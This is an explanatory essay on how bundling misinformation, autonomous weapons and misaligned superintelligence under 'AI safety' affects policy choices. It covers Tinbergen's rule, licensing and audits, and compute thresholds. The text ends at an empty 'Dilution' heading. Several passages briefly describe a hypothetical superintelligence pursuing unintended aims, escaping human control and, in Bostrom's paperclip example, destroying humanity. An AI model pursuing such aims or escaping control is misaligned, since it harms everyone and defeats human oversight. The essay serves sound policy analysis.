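# How bundling dissimilar AI harms under one label shapes which policies get adopted

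## What does the label "AI safety" cover, and who objects to that?

"AI safety" means preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and researchers apply the label to harms that have little in common, including misinformation, autonomous weapons and misaligned superintelligence. Misinformation is false or misleading content, such as a recording in a candidate's cloned voice that gives voters the wrong polling day. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision, such as a drone that picks out a truck with its own camera and strikes it. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a system given the trivial task of making paperclips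 turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory.

In its broad sense, "AI safety" covers problems as different as misinformation, which already circulates, autonomous weapons, whose use is deliberate, and superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. This makes it an umbrella term, a name that covers several different things and that people use to win attention, money or authority for all of them. Bundling means putting different harms under one name, in one law or under one agency. Critics of the broad use of "AI safety" think it leads governments to policies that suit none of the harms well. Its defenders answer that the harms share causes and remedies, and that a narrow meaning leaves out people whom AI already hurts.

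### How the name spread

Worry about AI catastrophe is older than the term "AI safety". Burden et al. begin with Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build advanced AI safely, a goal he called "Friendly AI". The institute later stopped trying to build such systems and focused on their dangers. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience.

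It is uncertain who coined the term "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a 2011 paper, but an award notice is weak evidence. There is better evidence for what happened next. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute recalls that researchers worried about human extinction took up the phrase around 2015. By this account, they wanted to make their work respectable, so they let the phrase also cover matters like preventing self-driving car crashes. The plan partly worked, but it also diluted the phrase. Yarin Gal, the writer's fellow research director at the institute, described his own field as AI safety but did not describe it as "AI existential safety". People concerned about extinction had popularised the longer phrase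 to counter this dilution. The account is one participant's reading of colleagues' motives, but it comes from within the group that later complained about the broadening, and it says that group began it.

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York tell a different history in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to widen over time, "horizontally" to new kinds of harm and "vertically" to milder ones. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now also covers the shunning of adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from the meaning of "safety" in safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. There, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.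 Relative to that definition, extinction risk and algorithmic bias are both later additions. Their examples of horizontal widening include AI-made propaganda that erodes democracy and a superintelligence that escapes human control.

So which harm seems out of place depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli admit that they chose theirs partly for convenience, because safety has a fairly settled meaning among engineers. They decline to judge whether the widening is progress.

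### The broad meaning becomes official

Governments took up the term in earnest in November 2023, when Britain convened a summit at Bletchley Park. The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its narrow purpose as the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Michael Frank sorted the discussions into four topics: misuse, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects of AI's spread through society, where he placed bias, lost jobs and disinformation. By his account, the last topic caused the most contention. Many civil society groups feared that attention to frontier models would push present harms aside, and most of those in town met separately at the British Library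 because the organisers had not invited them.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was broader than the summit's purpose. In it, 28 countries and the European Union expressed concern about models that slip out of human control and about disinformation that such models could amplify. They also affirmed the need to address human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, but did not mention weapons. In comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023), John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said the declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped that this was a tacit concession against the "existential risk" framing, though critics of broadening have since quoted the line as a complaint.

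In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's opening day, Kamala Harris (2023), then US vice president, argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity's existence, but asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly patient off a healthcare plan is not existential for that patient. She asked similar questions about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. A White House official's background note, preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023), listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's three goals.

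But Harris left military AI out of this full spectrum. She dealt with it later in the speech as a separate matter, covered by a political declaration on responsible military use whose signatories accept norms such as legal review and training. The fact sheet that the White House (2023) issued that day listed 31 countries that had joined the United States in endorsing it. Harris thus defined AI safety broadly enough to include disinformation and threats to humanity, while her administration handled weapons separately.

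The fact sheet also announced the first US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its staff were to test models for dangerous capabilities and help train a workforce. They were also to write technical guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. A Federal Register notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited outside organisations to join in nine tasks, including developing tools for authenticating digital content and criteria for workforce skills. NIST (2023) called this consortium a core element of the institute. But in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce singled out the evaluation of the most advanced models, and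 a list of tasks does not show how many people would work on each.

### The quarrel of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of executives, academics and others who advise the White House, heard two expert panels discuss what AI safety involves. Three days later the news site Semafor published *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* by its technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2024). The article plainly stated the objections to a broad definition of the term and included a reply.

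Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks' AI to make fair loans, since the risks are different and call for different thinking. He said most people who work on AI bias scorn the idea of extinction risk, and he suspected them of widening every word for anti-extinction work in order to kill it. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on existential risk, made a milder case for precision: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." He also guessed that "safety" was near its peak and that other adjectives would follow, and the official renamings of 2025 and 2026 proved him right.

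The article also raised a political concern. Someone who had attended the NAIAC meeting feared that a term covering both content moderation, which divides the parties, and bioweapons, which do not, would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of content moderation, illustrated the danger when he called the confusion of terms purposeful and said it served people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity programmes. Albergotti concluded that lumping the problems together exposes all of them to toxic politics and lowers the chances of progress on them. This effect is called spillover, in which opposition to a policy on one harm spreads to policies on other harms that share its label.

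Albergotti's main analogy was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He argued that no agency has the capacity to do that and also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check that products are safe and cut workplace carbon emissions, so AI's many effects should probably not share one blanket term. That is a reasonable argument against giving one agency every task, but it doesn't follow that the effects need separate terms. Americans talk about "workplace rights" as one subject even though different agencies deal with injuries and with discrimination. OSHA's own remit also covers dissimilar harms, since its inspectors deal with both falls from scaffolding and toxic dust.

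Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, denied that anyone had broadened the term. In an article in *Science* the previous July, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar had argued that making advanced AI safe includes managing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. She told Semafor that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems require, that safety teams at technology companies built on their work, and that the idea of safety was always broad. In her view, the British were redefining safety with their institute for technical problems of future advanced AI, and Harris had kept the older meaning. Nelson added that addressing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers has some support in both parties, which partly answers the fear of spillover.

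The insider's account of 2015 undercuts the claim that the term was once precise and outsiders later diluted it. The opposing claim that it was always broad is also too strong. Fearnley and Habli might seem to support Nelson because they treat extinction risk as a recent addition, but they also report that safety engineers traditionally gave systemic injustice a peripheral place, if any.

The committee still sided with Nelson. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024) states that "AI safety is expansive" and recommends that the US institute cover both near and distant risks, and simple decision systems as well as frontier models. It includes AI in targeted warfare as an example of how automation can distance human operators from the consequences of their actions. The members favoured this broad scope because they held that safety depends on how people use a system. They cited a finding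 that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what the systems could do, and not at how they interact with people or affect society. They also called the evidence for catastrophic risk largely speculative "for now". The capabilities of later models have partly overtaken that early 2024 judgement, above all in cyberattack.

People on Nelson's side of the divide also had doubts. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, agreed that politicians gain from joining the two camps under one label. But *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) argued that the label narrows the remedies officials consider. Officials who think in terms of safety turn to standards, audits and reporting requirements, and they leave alone the surveillance and the weakening of workers' power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable. Chen drew a parallel from the work of the political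 scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence, but on Murakawa's reading reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy instead of ending the violence. Chen's article appeared two weeks after the summit, so the parallel was a prediction that could not yet be tested against any AI policy.

### One name, one law, one agency

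Yudkowsky and Aguirre object to using one name for different harms, while Albergotti uses the OSHA comparison to argue against having one agency handle them. Legislators could also put rules for several harms into one law that passes or fails as a whole. People often conflate the shared name, agency and law, but a government can adopt any one of them without the others.

In the White House announcements of November 2023, Harris used one label for nearly everything, but the administration divided the work. It assigned AI models to NIST and guidance on the government's own use of AI to the Office of Management and Budget, and it addressed military AI through a declaration among states. The Federal Communications Commission was exploring its own measures against fraudulent robocalls. The nearest thing to a single law was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which was not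 an act of Congress. Victor Zhenyi Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) found that the order placed civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign model training under the heading of safety.

Wang also compared two texts that use "safety" for nearly opposite purposes. In the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, it means limiting discrimination and other harms from a system in ordinary use. In SB 1047, a bill then before California's governor, it meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a developer could satisfy one text and fail the other. Wang calls such a word a "boundary object" because it lets groups cooperate on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. On this view the vagueness is useful, because it brought together in one executive order people who would not have signed each other's definitions. It also means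 that a reader who sees "AI safety" in a bill's title learns very little about which harm the bill addresses.

### What the complaint has to prove

The complaint against the umbrella term runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- The label affects what governments adopt. Lawmakers would pass different measures, or fund different work, if the harms went by separate names.
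- What governments adopt fits each harm badly. A policy instrument is the tool a law uses, such as a ban, a licence, an audit or a disclosure duty. A mismatch is an instrument that cannot reduce the harm it was meant for, or does so only by accident.
- The label is the cause of the bad fit.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Spillover, if it happens, supports only the claim that the label affects adoption. If a well-designed bioweapons rule fails because voters associate it with image generators, that is a loss, but the rule itself is not at fault. Bad fit can also have causes unrelated to the label. A legislature might require watermarks because companies offered to provide them, or leave out weapons because another committee handles defence, and it would do the same if nobody had ever used the term "AI safety". Chen comes closest to making all three claims,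 since he thinks the term itself leads officials to favour audits over stronger remedies.

None of the people Semafor quoted named a law that had passed, failed or changed because of the term. They relied on their own expectations and on an embarrassment at Google, whose Gemini model had drawn America's founders as Black. That was reasonable in March 2024, when there were few AI laws to examine. The claim that the term affects legislation remains the hardest to establish, because testing it means comparing what lawmakers did with what they would have done about the same harm under another name.

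## What would each harm need if it were handled alone?

To judge whether a policy fits a harm badly, one needs some idea of what would fit it well. One way to get this is to ask how a government would deal with each harm if the other two did not exist. The answers differ because different people cause the three harms, in different places and under different laws.

| | Misinformation | Autonomous weapons | Misaligned superintelligence |
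|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it? | Almost anyone: fraudsters, campaigns, foreign states, people who share in good faith | Armed forces, and armed groups that can build or buy the weapons | The few developers that can pay for the largest training runs |
| Do they intend harm? | Often the maker does; those who pass it on seldom do | Yes, to an enemy; harm to civilians may be a mistake | No |
| Where can someone stop it? | On the platform and with the user | In the state that buys the weapon, and on the battlefield | In the developer's lab |
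| Who has legal authority? | National legislatures, courts, election and consumer agencies | Each state over its own forces; over others only by agreement | The government of the country where the lab is |
| What limits action? | Free speech | Sovereignty and military secrecy | Trade secrets, and fear of falling behind rivals |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | In part, through corrections and compensation | Not the deaths, though a state can withdraw a faulty weapon | Probably not, once people lose control of the system |

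Intent affects which threats work. A government can deter a fraudster who clones voices by threatening prison. The same threat does little to stop a company from losing control of its own system, since the company never wanted that outcome and would suffer from it too. A rule for that company has to make it more careful than it would otherwise be. Whether anyone can undo the damage affects when a rule must take effect. A court can award damages after a deepfake has ruined someone's reputation, and the prospect of paying will restrain other people. No court would exist after a superintelligence had killed everyone, so a law on superintelligence can't rely on compensation.

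The table simplifies these harms. Misinformation is a mixed category, because when a chatbot mistakenly gives a voter the wrong polling day, the error comes from a developer's product and no one meant to deceive. A government could also build a superintelligence, and sovereignty and secrecy would then be obstacles for outsiders, as they are with weapons.

Even so, the comparison provides a test of whether a policy instrument fits a harm. The instrument must bind someone who can prevent the harm, take effect before the damage is irreparable, and lie within the legal power of the body that applies it. It does not have to address the whole harm alone.

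### Tinbergen's rule

If the harms need different things, a government has to work out how many policy instruments it needs. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the classic answer in 1952, in a theory of economic policy that took the aims as given and treated the means as the unknowns. In his plain-language version, "the range of aims will influence the range of means needed".

The exact version of the rule comes from counting unknowns. Tinbergen described an economy by a set of linear equations. Its variables include targets, such as employment, for which the government has a desired value, and instruments, such as tax rates, which the government sets. A set of linear equations normally has exactly one solution only if it has as many unknowns as equations. A forecaster knows the instruments and solves for the targets and the remaining variables, while a policymaker starts from the desired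 targets and solves for the instruments and the same remaining variables. Both use the same equations, so both problems can normally have exactly one solution only if there are as many instruments as targets. With fewer instruments, a government will usually miss at least one target. With more, it can choose among several ways of hitting them all. A government therefore needs at least as many independent instruments as independent targets. Two taxes that always move employment and prices in the same proportion count as one instrument.

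If AI harms need different levels of regulation, a government that regulates them all equally strictly will get some of them wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misinformation needs a strictness of 1, autonomous weapons 4 and misaligned superintelligence 10. A single setting of 5 misses these by 4, 1 and 5. Squaring the misses, so that large ones count for more, and adding them gives a loss of 16 + 1 + 25 = 42. No other single setting does better, because 5 is the average of the three needs and the average always minimises squared loss. If the government can set the strictness separately for each harm, it can match all three needs and the loss is zero.

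The loss in the example also depends on how far apart the needs are. If the three harms had needed settings of 4, 5 and 6, the loss from a single setting of 5 would have been only 2. A government can sometimes avoid most of the loss with fewer than three dials. If misinformation and weapons share one dial at 2.5 and superintelligence has its own at 10, the loss falls from 42 to 4.5.

A government might reasonably give superintelligence more weight because its harm is irreversible. At ten times the weight of each of the other harms, the best single setting rises to 8.75. That is nearly right for superintelligence but far too strict for misinformation, so the government would restrict a great deal of lawful speech to control a few laboratories.

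One instrument is enough if it affects every target and the same setting happens to be right for each. The rule also assumes that overshooting is as bad as falling short. If each harm only needed *at least* its own level of strictness, a single setting of 10 would satisfy all three, and the only objection would be the burden on everyone else. The rule doesn't require a dedicated instrument for each target. In most economic models, every instrument affects several targets, and the government has to solve for all the settings together. If a legal limit fixes an instrument's setting, as a free speech guarantee might by ruling out any ban on false statements, the government has to find another instrument.

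Later writers on policy design have moved from counting tools to studying how they combine. In *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, del Rio and Howlett (2013) observed that policies increasingly come in complex packages. According to *The purpose of policy portfolios*, policymakers have to make the parts of such a mix work together, and cannot control everything its success depends on. A government unsure whether any one tool will work may also want several for a single target.

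Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of policy instruments, not the names, laws or agencies they fall under. A single AI act could fully satisfy it with a takedown duty for platforms, a testing rule for weapons and a licence for frontier developers. Under this rule, bundling is a problem only if it leads lawmakers to use fewer instruments than they otherwise would, or the same setting for every harm.

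### Four common instruments against three harms

Tinbergen's dials differ only in their settings, but real policy instruments also differ in kind. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (*George Washington Law Review*, 2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four kinds that dominate American proposals. They think regulation has a problem similar to the "alignment problem" of building AI whose aims match people's, because what a rule makes people do can drift away from what its makers wanted.

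They divide this defect into two parts. "Regulatory mismatch" means that an instrument has no substantial likelihood of reducing the harm it targets. This is a little broader than the earlier definition of mismatch because it includes instruments that could work but probably won't. "Value conflict" means that the goals of regulation conflict and nobody has acknowledged the trade-off. For example, an agency needs data on race to check an algorithm for racial bias, but privacy rules require it to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 US agencies required to assess whether they treated groups equally, 21 reported data obstacles of this kind. Tinbergen had warned that the aims of a policy may be "mutually contradictory" before anyone has chosen the means.

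Their main example of mismatch is a proposal to restrict large language models to prevent bioweapons. They replied that libraries and smaller models offer much of the same information, and that governments would do better to investigate firms that make genetic material to order but have not joined the industry's screening scheme. Their point about information relied on a comparison between Wikipedia and the chatbots of 2023, and is now dated because models have become far more capable. Their advice to look for the step that a rule can best control still holds.

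The four instruments differ in who receives information and who can refuse permission. Under a disclosure duty, a company gives the public information about its system. Under registration, it gives information to the government, usually before it may operate. Under licensing, it needs the government's permission to operate. In an audit, someone checks the system or the company against a standard, usually after release.

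Guha and colleagues looked at how each has worked outside AI, or in its early uses within it:

- Disclosure helps when people can understand the information, act on it and check it. US food regulators gave up random checks of nutrition labels, and the accuracy of some 500,000 labels came to depend largely on the industry. When a 2020 order told federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used, at best half of those with known uses complied. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition.
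- Registration needs enforcement. In one sample of US clinical trials, almost 55% broke the federal reporting rules, and officials were unwilling to impose penalties.
- Licensing needs a standard that applicants can meet or fail. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, and could do so because each device has a stated use. A general model has no single use against which to test it.
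- Auditing needs access and independence. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised an audit that outsiders could read only after signing a confidentiality agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions that its own auditors asked.

The following table applies these lessons to the three harms.

| | Misinformation | Autonomous weapons | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
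| Disclosure | Honest makers label their content; deceivers leave the label off | Armies keep such details secret, and the people under attack could not use them | Shows outsiders what the lab knows, but the lab may not know of the danger |
| Registration | Too many models and users to list | Each state would be registering its own weapons with itself | Tells a government who is training what, but does not stop them |
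| Licensing | People would need permission to use ordinary tools of expression | Can restrict exports, but the state that grants the licence is often also the customer | Can block a training run or a release, if officials can recognise a dangerous one |
| Auditing | Can check a platform's procedures, but not the truth of every post | Military testers can measure errors; outsiders rarely get access | Can check a lab's tests and security, but has no agreed standard for safe aims |

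All four instruments assume a maker whom the authorities can find and who will mostly obey. The companies that build frontier models fit that description, but an anonymous account that spreads a forged recording does not, and a defence ministry can usually exempt itself. The instruments therefore come closest to fitting superintelligence, which suggests that a law written around them would neglect misinformation and weapons.

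Licensing is an incomplete fit even for superintelligence. It binds the right party at the right time, but Guha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. Without one, a licensing office could approve a dangerous training run that it had the power to stop.

Addressing one harm can also conflict with addressing another. Restricting open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is one way to keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands. But outside researchers use open models to find faults, and Guha and colleagues note that bias is easier to assess when a model is open. Similarly, a platform that publishes how it filters content lets outsiders check its work but also helps people evade the filter. A law meant to solve all the harms at once would have to settle such conflicts or leave companies and officials to settle them out of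 public view.

A government that faced only misinformation would probably start with deceivers and the platforms that carry their material. It might ban narrow kinds of deception, such as impersonating an election official, and require platforms to remove them quickly. Labels would help honest producers show that their material is genuine. If it faced only autonomous weapons, it would write rules for its own forces on testing and human control, restrict exports, and seek agreements with other states, because its own laws can't bind their armies. If it faced only misaligned superintelligence, it would want to know who was training the largest systems, have outsiders test them, and be able to halt a training run. It would need other states' cooperation here too, because a laboratory abroad could do the same damage.

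Much of the response to these harms would come from bans, liability and treaties, which fall outside the four instruments that Guha and colleagues examined. They also focused on the United States and set political feasibility aside, so their article helps to judge whether a policy fits a harm but cannot show whether a label led anyone to adopt it. They warn that a disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it bans everyone who can't afford it, and that a compulsory audit before release works as a licence. A count of a law's instruments for Tinbergen's purposes should therefore classify them by their effects, whatever the law calls them.

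They prefer a policy that could address several harms, "adverse event" reporting, in which companies would report accidents and misuse to the government, much as drug makers report side effects. The argument for it is that regulators lack information. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Stanford HAI's earlier summary of the same research, warned that misaligned regulation is almost certain while only a few companies have good information about the risks. Reporting would suit voice-clone fraud well, because officials can apply what they learn from early cases to later ones. It would suit superintelligence only to the extent that smaller failures came first and resembled the large one.

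### What a compute threshold catches

Rules aimed at the most advanced models need a way to identify them. Many use a threshold for training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Several American texts have used a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which special duties apply. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 and imposes heavier duties on models above it.

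According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more training compute. Compute is thus a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for the power to do harm. Models above the threshold face tests for dangerous capabilities, reporting duties and incident monitoring.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip, would need more than 3,000 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer with 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Few organisations can do that, and they are the ones that could plausibly build a superintelligence. A developer can also estimate its total before training starts. The threshold therefore passes the test of fit, because it identifies the right developers early enough for a regulator to act.

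A deepfake generator falls far below the threshold. If a company trained an image generator on 256 of the same chips for 30 days, it would use about 6.6 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/150 of the threshold. The person who does the damage needs much less. Adapting a downloaded generator to one victim's face might take one chip for an hour, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations, which is about one 28-millionth of the threshold.

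For a drone that recognises trucks, one can estimate the number of training operations from the images used. Suppose its model needs 10^10 operations to process an image, and training takes three times as many because it also involves calculating corrections to the model. If the developer shows it 100,000 images 100 times each, the total is 3 × 10^10 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^17 operations. The threshold is more than 300 million times higher. The model can be this small because it has one narrow task, and it must be small to run on a chip the drone can carry.

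These are round assumptions chosen to show the scale. A large video generator would come closer to the threshold and might cross it, but no plausible correction would bring the drone up to it. Some models above the threshold can also write propaganda or help a general plan a strike. The threshold would cover these models only because of their size, and the resulting duties would mostly concern other dangers.

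Researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds work well even for frontier models. Guha and colleagues argue that better algorithms let small models do what only large ones could do before, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. They also expect companies to design around thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just under the limit. The computer scientist Sara Hooker also published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024.

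Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. Because compute is fairly easy to measure, the paper recommends that regulators use it to choose which models to examine, but not base high-stakes decisions directly on it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) grants that one critical paper raises relevant problems, but faults it for a lack of nuance about what thresholds can and should do.

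The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject a law that treated every model under the threshold as safe. They differ over whether the threshold is worth having as a rough first filter, which depends on whether officials keep updating it and whether proper tests follow. If nobody updates it, dangerous models will fall below it as algorithms improve, and ordinary models will rise above it as chips get cheaper. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had passed 10^26, which has almost certainly changed.

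No threshold would work for the other two harms. Lawmakers would have to lower it to about 10^23 to cover the image generator in the example, and to about 10^17 to cover the drone. A threshold of 10^17 would also cover student projects and apps that identify garden birds. Lawmakers would then have a very long list of models and still couldn't tell which one was the weapon, because the same model that finds trucks for a drone could count them for a highway department.

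## How can a shared label change which policies get adopted?

A shared label can affect a law only by changing what people do. It might change which problem a minister worries about, whom a campaigner will work with, which committee receives a bill, what its drafters write or how legislators vote. Political scientists have studied all of these steps, though mostly on subjects other than AI. Their work suggests five ways a label could affect policy: attention, coalition, assignment, dilution and spillover. Each leads to different expectations about AI laws, and different evidence would count against each.

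### Attention

Officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, so a harm has to get onto their agenda before they will act on it. The best-known account of how this happens is the political scientist John Kingdon's, from 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". A crisis can open a window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur", an advocate who promotes a proposal and watches for a chance to use it.

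A shared label could let a single scandal help a wider range of proposals. Suppose a forged recording of a candidate causes a scandal just before an election. If officials regard it as an election problem, the scandal helps people proposing election rules, but if they regard it as an AI safety problem, advocates of government testing for frontier models can offer their proposal as part of the answer. If shared labels have this effect, hearings and bills on frontier models should increase after deepfake scandals. Without such an increase, this explanation would look doubtful.

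Attention to one AI harm may well reduce attention to another under the same label. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* explains sudden policy changes partly by the limits of human attention. People consider only one or a few sides of a complicated question, and may change their behaviour abruptly when they notice another. If officials treat AI safety this way, a deepfake scandal will take up time they might have spent on superintelligence. At the time of the Bletchley summit, civil society groups had the opposite worry, that superintelligence would draw attention away from current harms.

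Legislators may respond to public attention to some aspects of AI but not others. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and classified them by whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition between countries. When the public wrote more about AI in general, or about its economic promise, members of Congress tended to follow. When the public wrote more about ethics, which included safety and bias, they did not, even though they mentioned ethics almost as often as innovation (413 messages against 417). The study measured Twitter messages, not legislation, and its data predate the chatbots that made AI a household subject.

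Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that striking events do not always open a policy window. Much depends on whether the causes of the harm are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Later scholars added a separate "decision window", in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether a proposal becomes law. A scandal may therefore put all the AI harms under the label on the agenda and still produce no law on any of them.

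### Coalition

A proposal needs allies to get through the decision window, and a vague name can help attract them. Béland and Cox call an idea a "coalition magnet" if it is ambiguous enough to appeal to groups with different interests and if skilled advocates use it to bring those groups together. One of their examples is sustainability, which environmentalists and industry could both endorse.

Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, tested the idea on childcare for young children in four countries. In Germany and South Korea, politicians presented childcare as the answer to several threats to the country's future, and conservatives who might have opposed it came to support it. In Japan, politicians presented it mainly as a way to raise the low birth rate, and in England they tied it to a scattered set of government priorities. Between 2010 and 2018,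 the share of Korean children under three in childcare rose from 38% to 63%, while England's share was 38% near the end of the period, slightly below its 2010 level. The contrast between Germany and Japan is weaker. From 2005 to 2018, the share rose from 17% to 38% in Germany and from 16% to 32% in Japan, so Japan did nearly as well on this measure despite its narrower argument, though it spent less per child.

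Childcare also differs from AI safety because it is one policy that addresses many problems. Parents, employers and people worried about the birth rate can support it for different reasons and still want the same nurseries. "AI safety" is a name for many problems, so people who agree on the name may want different laws, and their agreement could end when somebody starts drafting them.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a closer parallel because it too was a name for many things. Rip and Voß (2013) describe how the term spread in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*. In the 1990s many scientists who worked at that scale thought of themselves as chemists or materials scientists and saw little need for the word. Eric Drexler had the grand vision, and his Foresight Institute promoted "molecular manufacturing",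 the building of products molecule by molecule. In 1997 Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation organised a meeting to bring together scattered work across federal agencies, which seldom cooperated on science. That led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in early 2000. Other governments then competed to fund the field, and research centres put the word in their names.

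Once the name "nanotechnology" brought money, it mattered who could use it. Mainstream scientists dismissed Drexler's programme as science fiction, even though one of his main critics, the chemist Richard Smalley, had earlier been inspired by it. Drexler replied that the official work was superficial and that his was the real nanotechnology, but he lost the argument. Those who had popularised "AI safety" out of fear of extinction lost control of their term in a similar way. Later, public debate about the risks of nanotechnology treated it as a single thing, and the European Commission responded by writing "nanotechnologies" in the plural. Rip and Voß conclude that once institutions have adopted an umbrella term, people can escape it only by giving something up.

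If "AI safety" works as a coalition magnet, groups should support measures under that label that they would otherwise ignore. A civil rights group might testify for tests of frontier models because the same bill covers biased algorithms. The label would have added nothing if each group defended only its own clauses, or if the same allies also supported single-harm laws. This route may work less well for regulation than the two examples suggest, because childcare and nanotechnology were spending programmes, and a budget can grow until every partner has a share. A regulation burdens particular companies or officials, who have a strong reason to fight it.

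### Assignment

An issue's name also influences who people think should be in charge of it. Baumgartner and Jones argue that policy on a subject often stays the same for decades because the shared understanding of the subject (the "policy image") and the institution with authority over it (the "venue") support each other. Together they can create a "policy monopoly", in which insiders control the decisions and dismiss everyone else as uninformed.

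Officials who hear an AI harm called a safety problem would infer that it calls for engineers and give it to a standards agency. The agency's staff would write technical standards, because that is what they know how to do. Lawyers and election officials would then have to ask the agency for a hearing. A forged recording of a candidate might lead to research on watermarks if it went to a standards agency, to prosecutions if it went to a fraud office, and to campaign rules if it went to an election authority.

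Advocates look for a friendly venue. The American campaign against tobacco companies advanced mostly through new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted, and it ended in a settlement that cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes a related tactic called "subsystem shopping". Advocates who use it choose the policy field in which people will discuss an issue, such as insurance or criminal justice, whereas venue shopping is a choice between institutions, such as a court and a legislature.

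Researchers studied AI measures that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. AI did not yet belong to an established policy field, and sponsors won support from both parties by keeping it out of the most partisan ones. This suggests that a vague subject at first gives advocates more choice of venue, and that the choice narrows once AI becomes its own field. However, the researchers picked only measures that had passed, so they could not show that similar bills failed because they lacked a suitable field. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited answered the survey.

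If labels determine which body handles a harm, relabeling the harm should move it to a different body. US evidence from November 2023 is mixed. NIST's new safety institute received work on watermarks and algorithmic discrimination, which an elections or civil rights agency might otherwise have led, but military AI stayed with diplomats and the armed forces. A shared label probably matters most for harms that no established institution already claims.

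### Dilution

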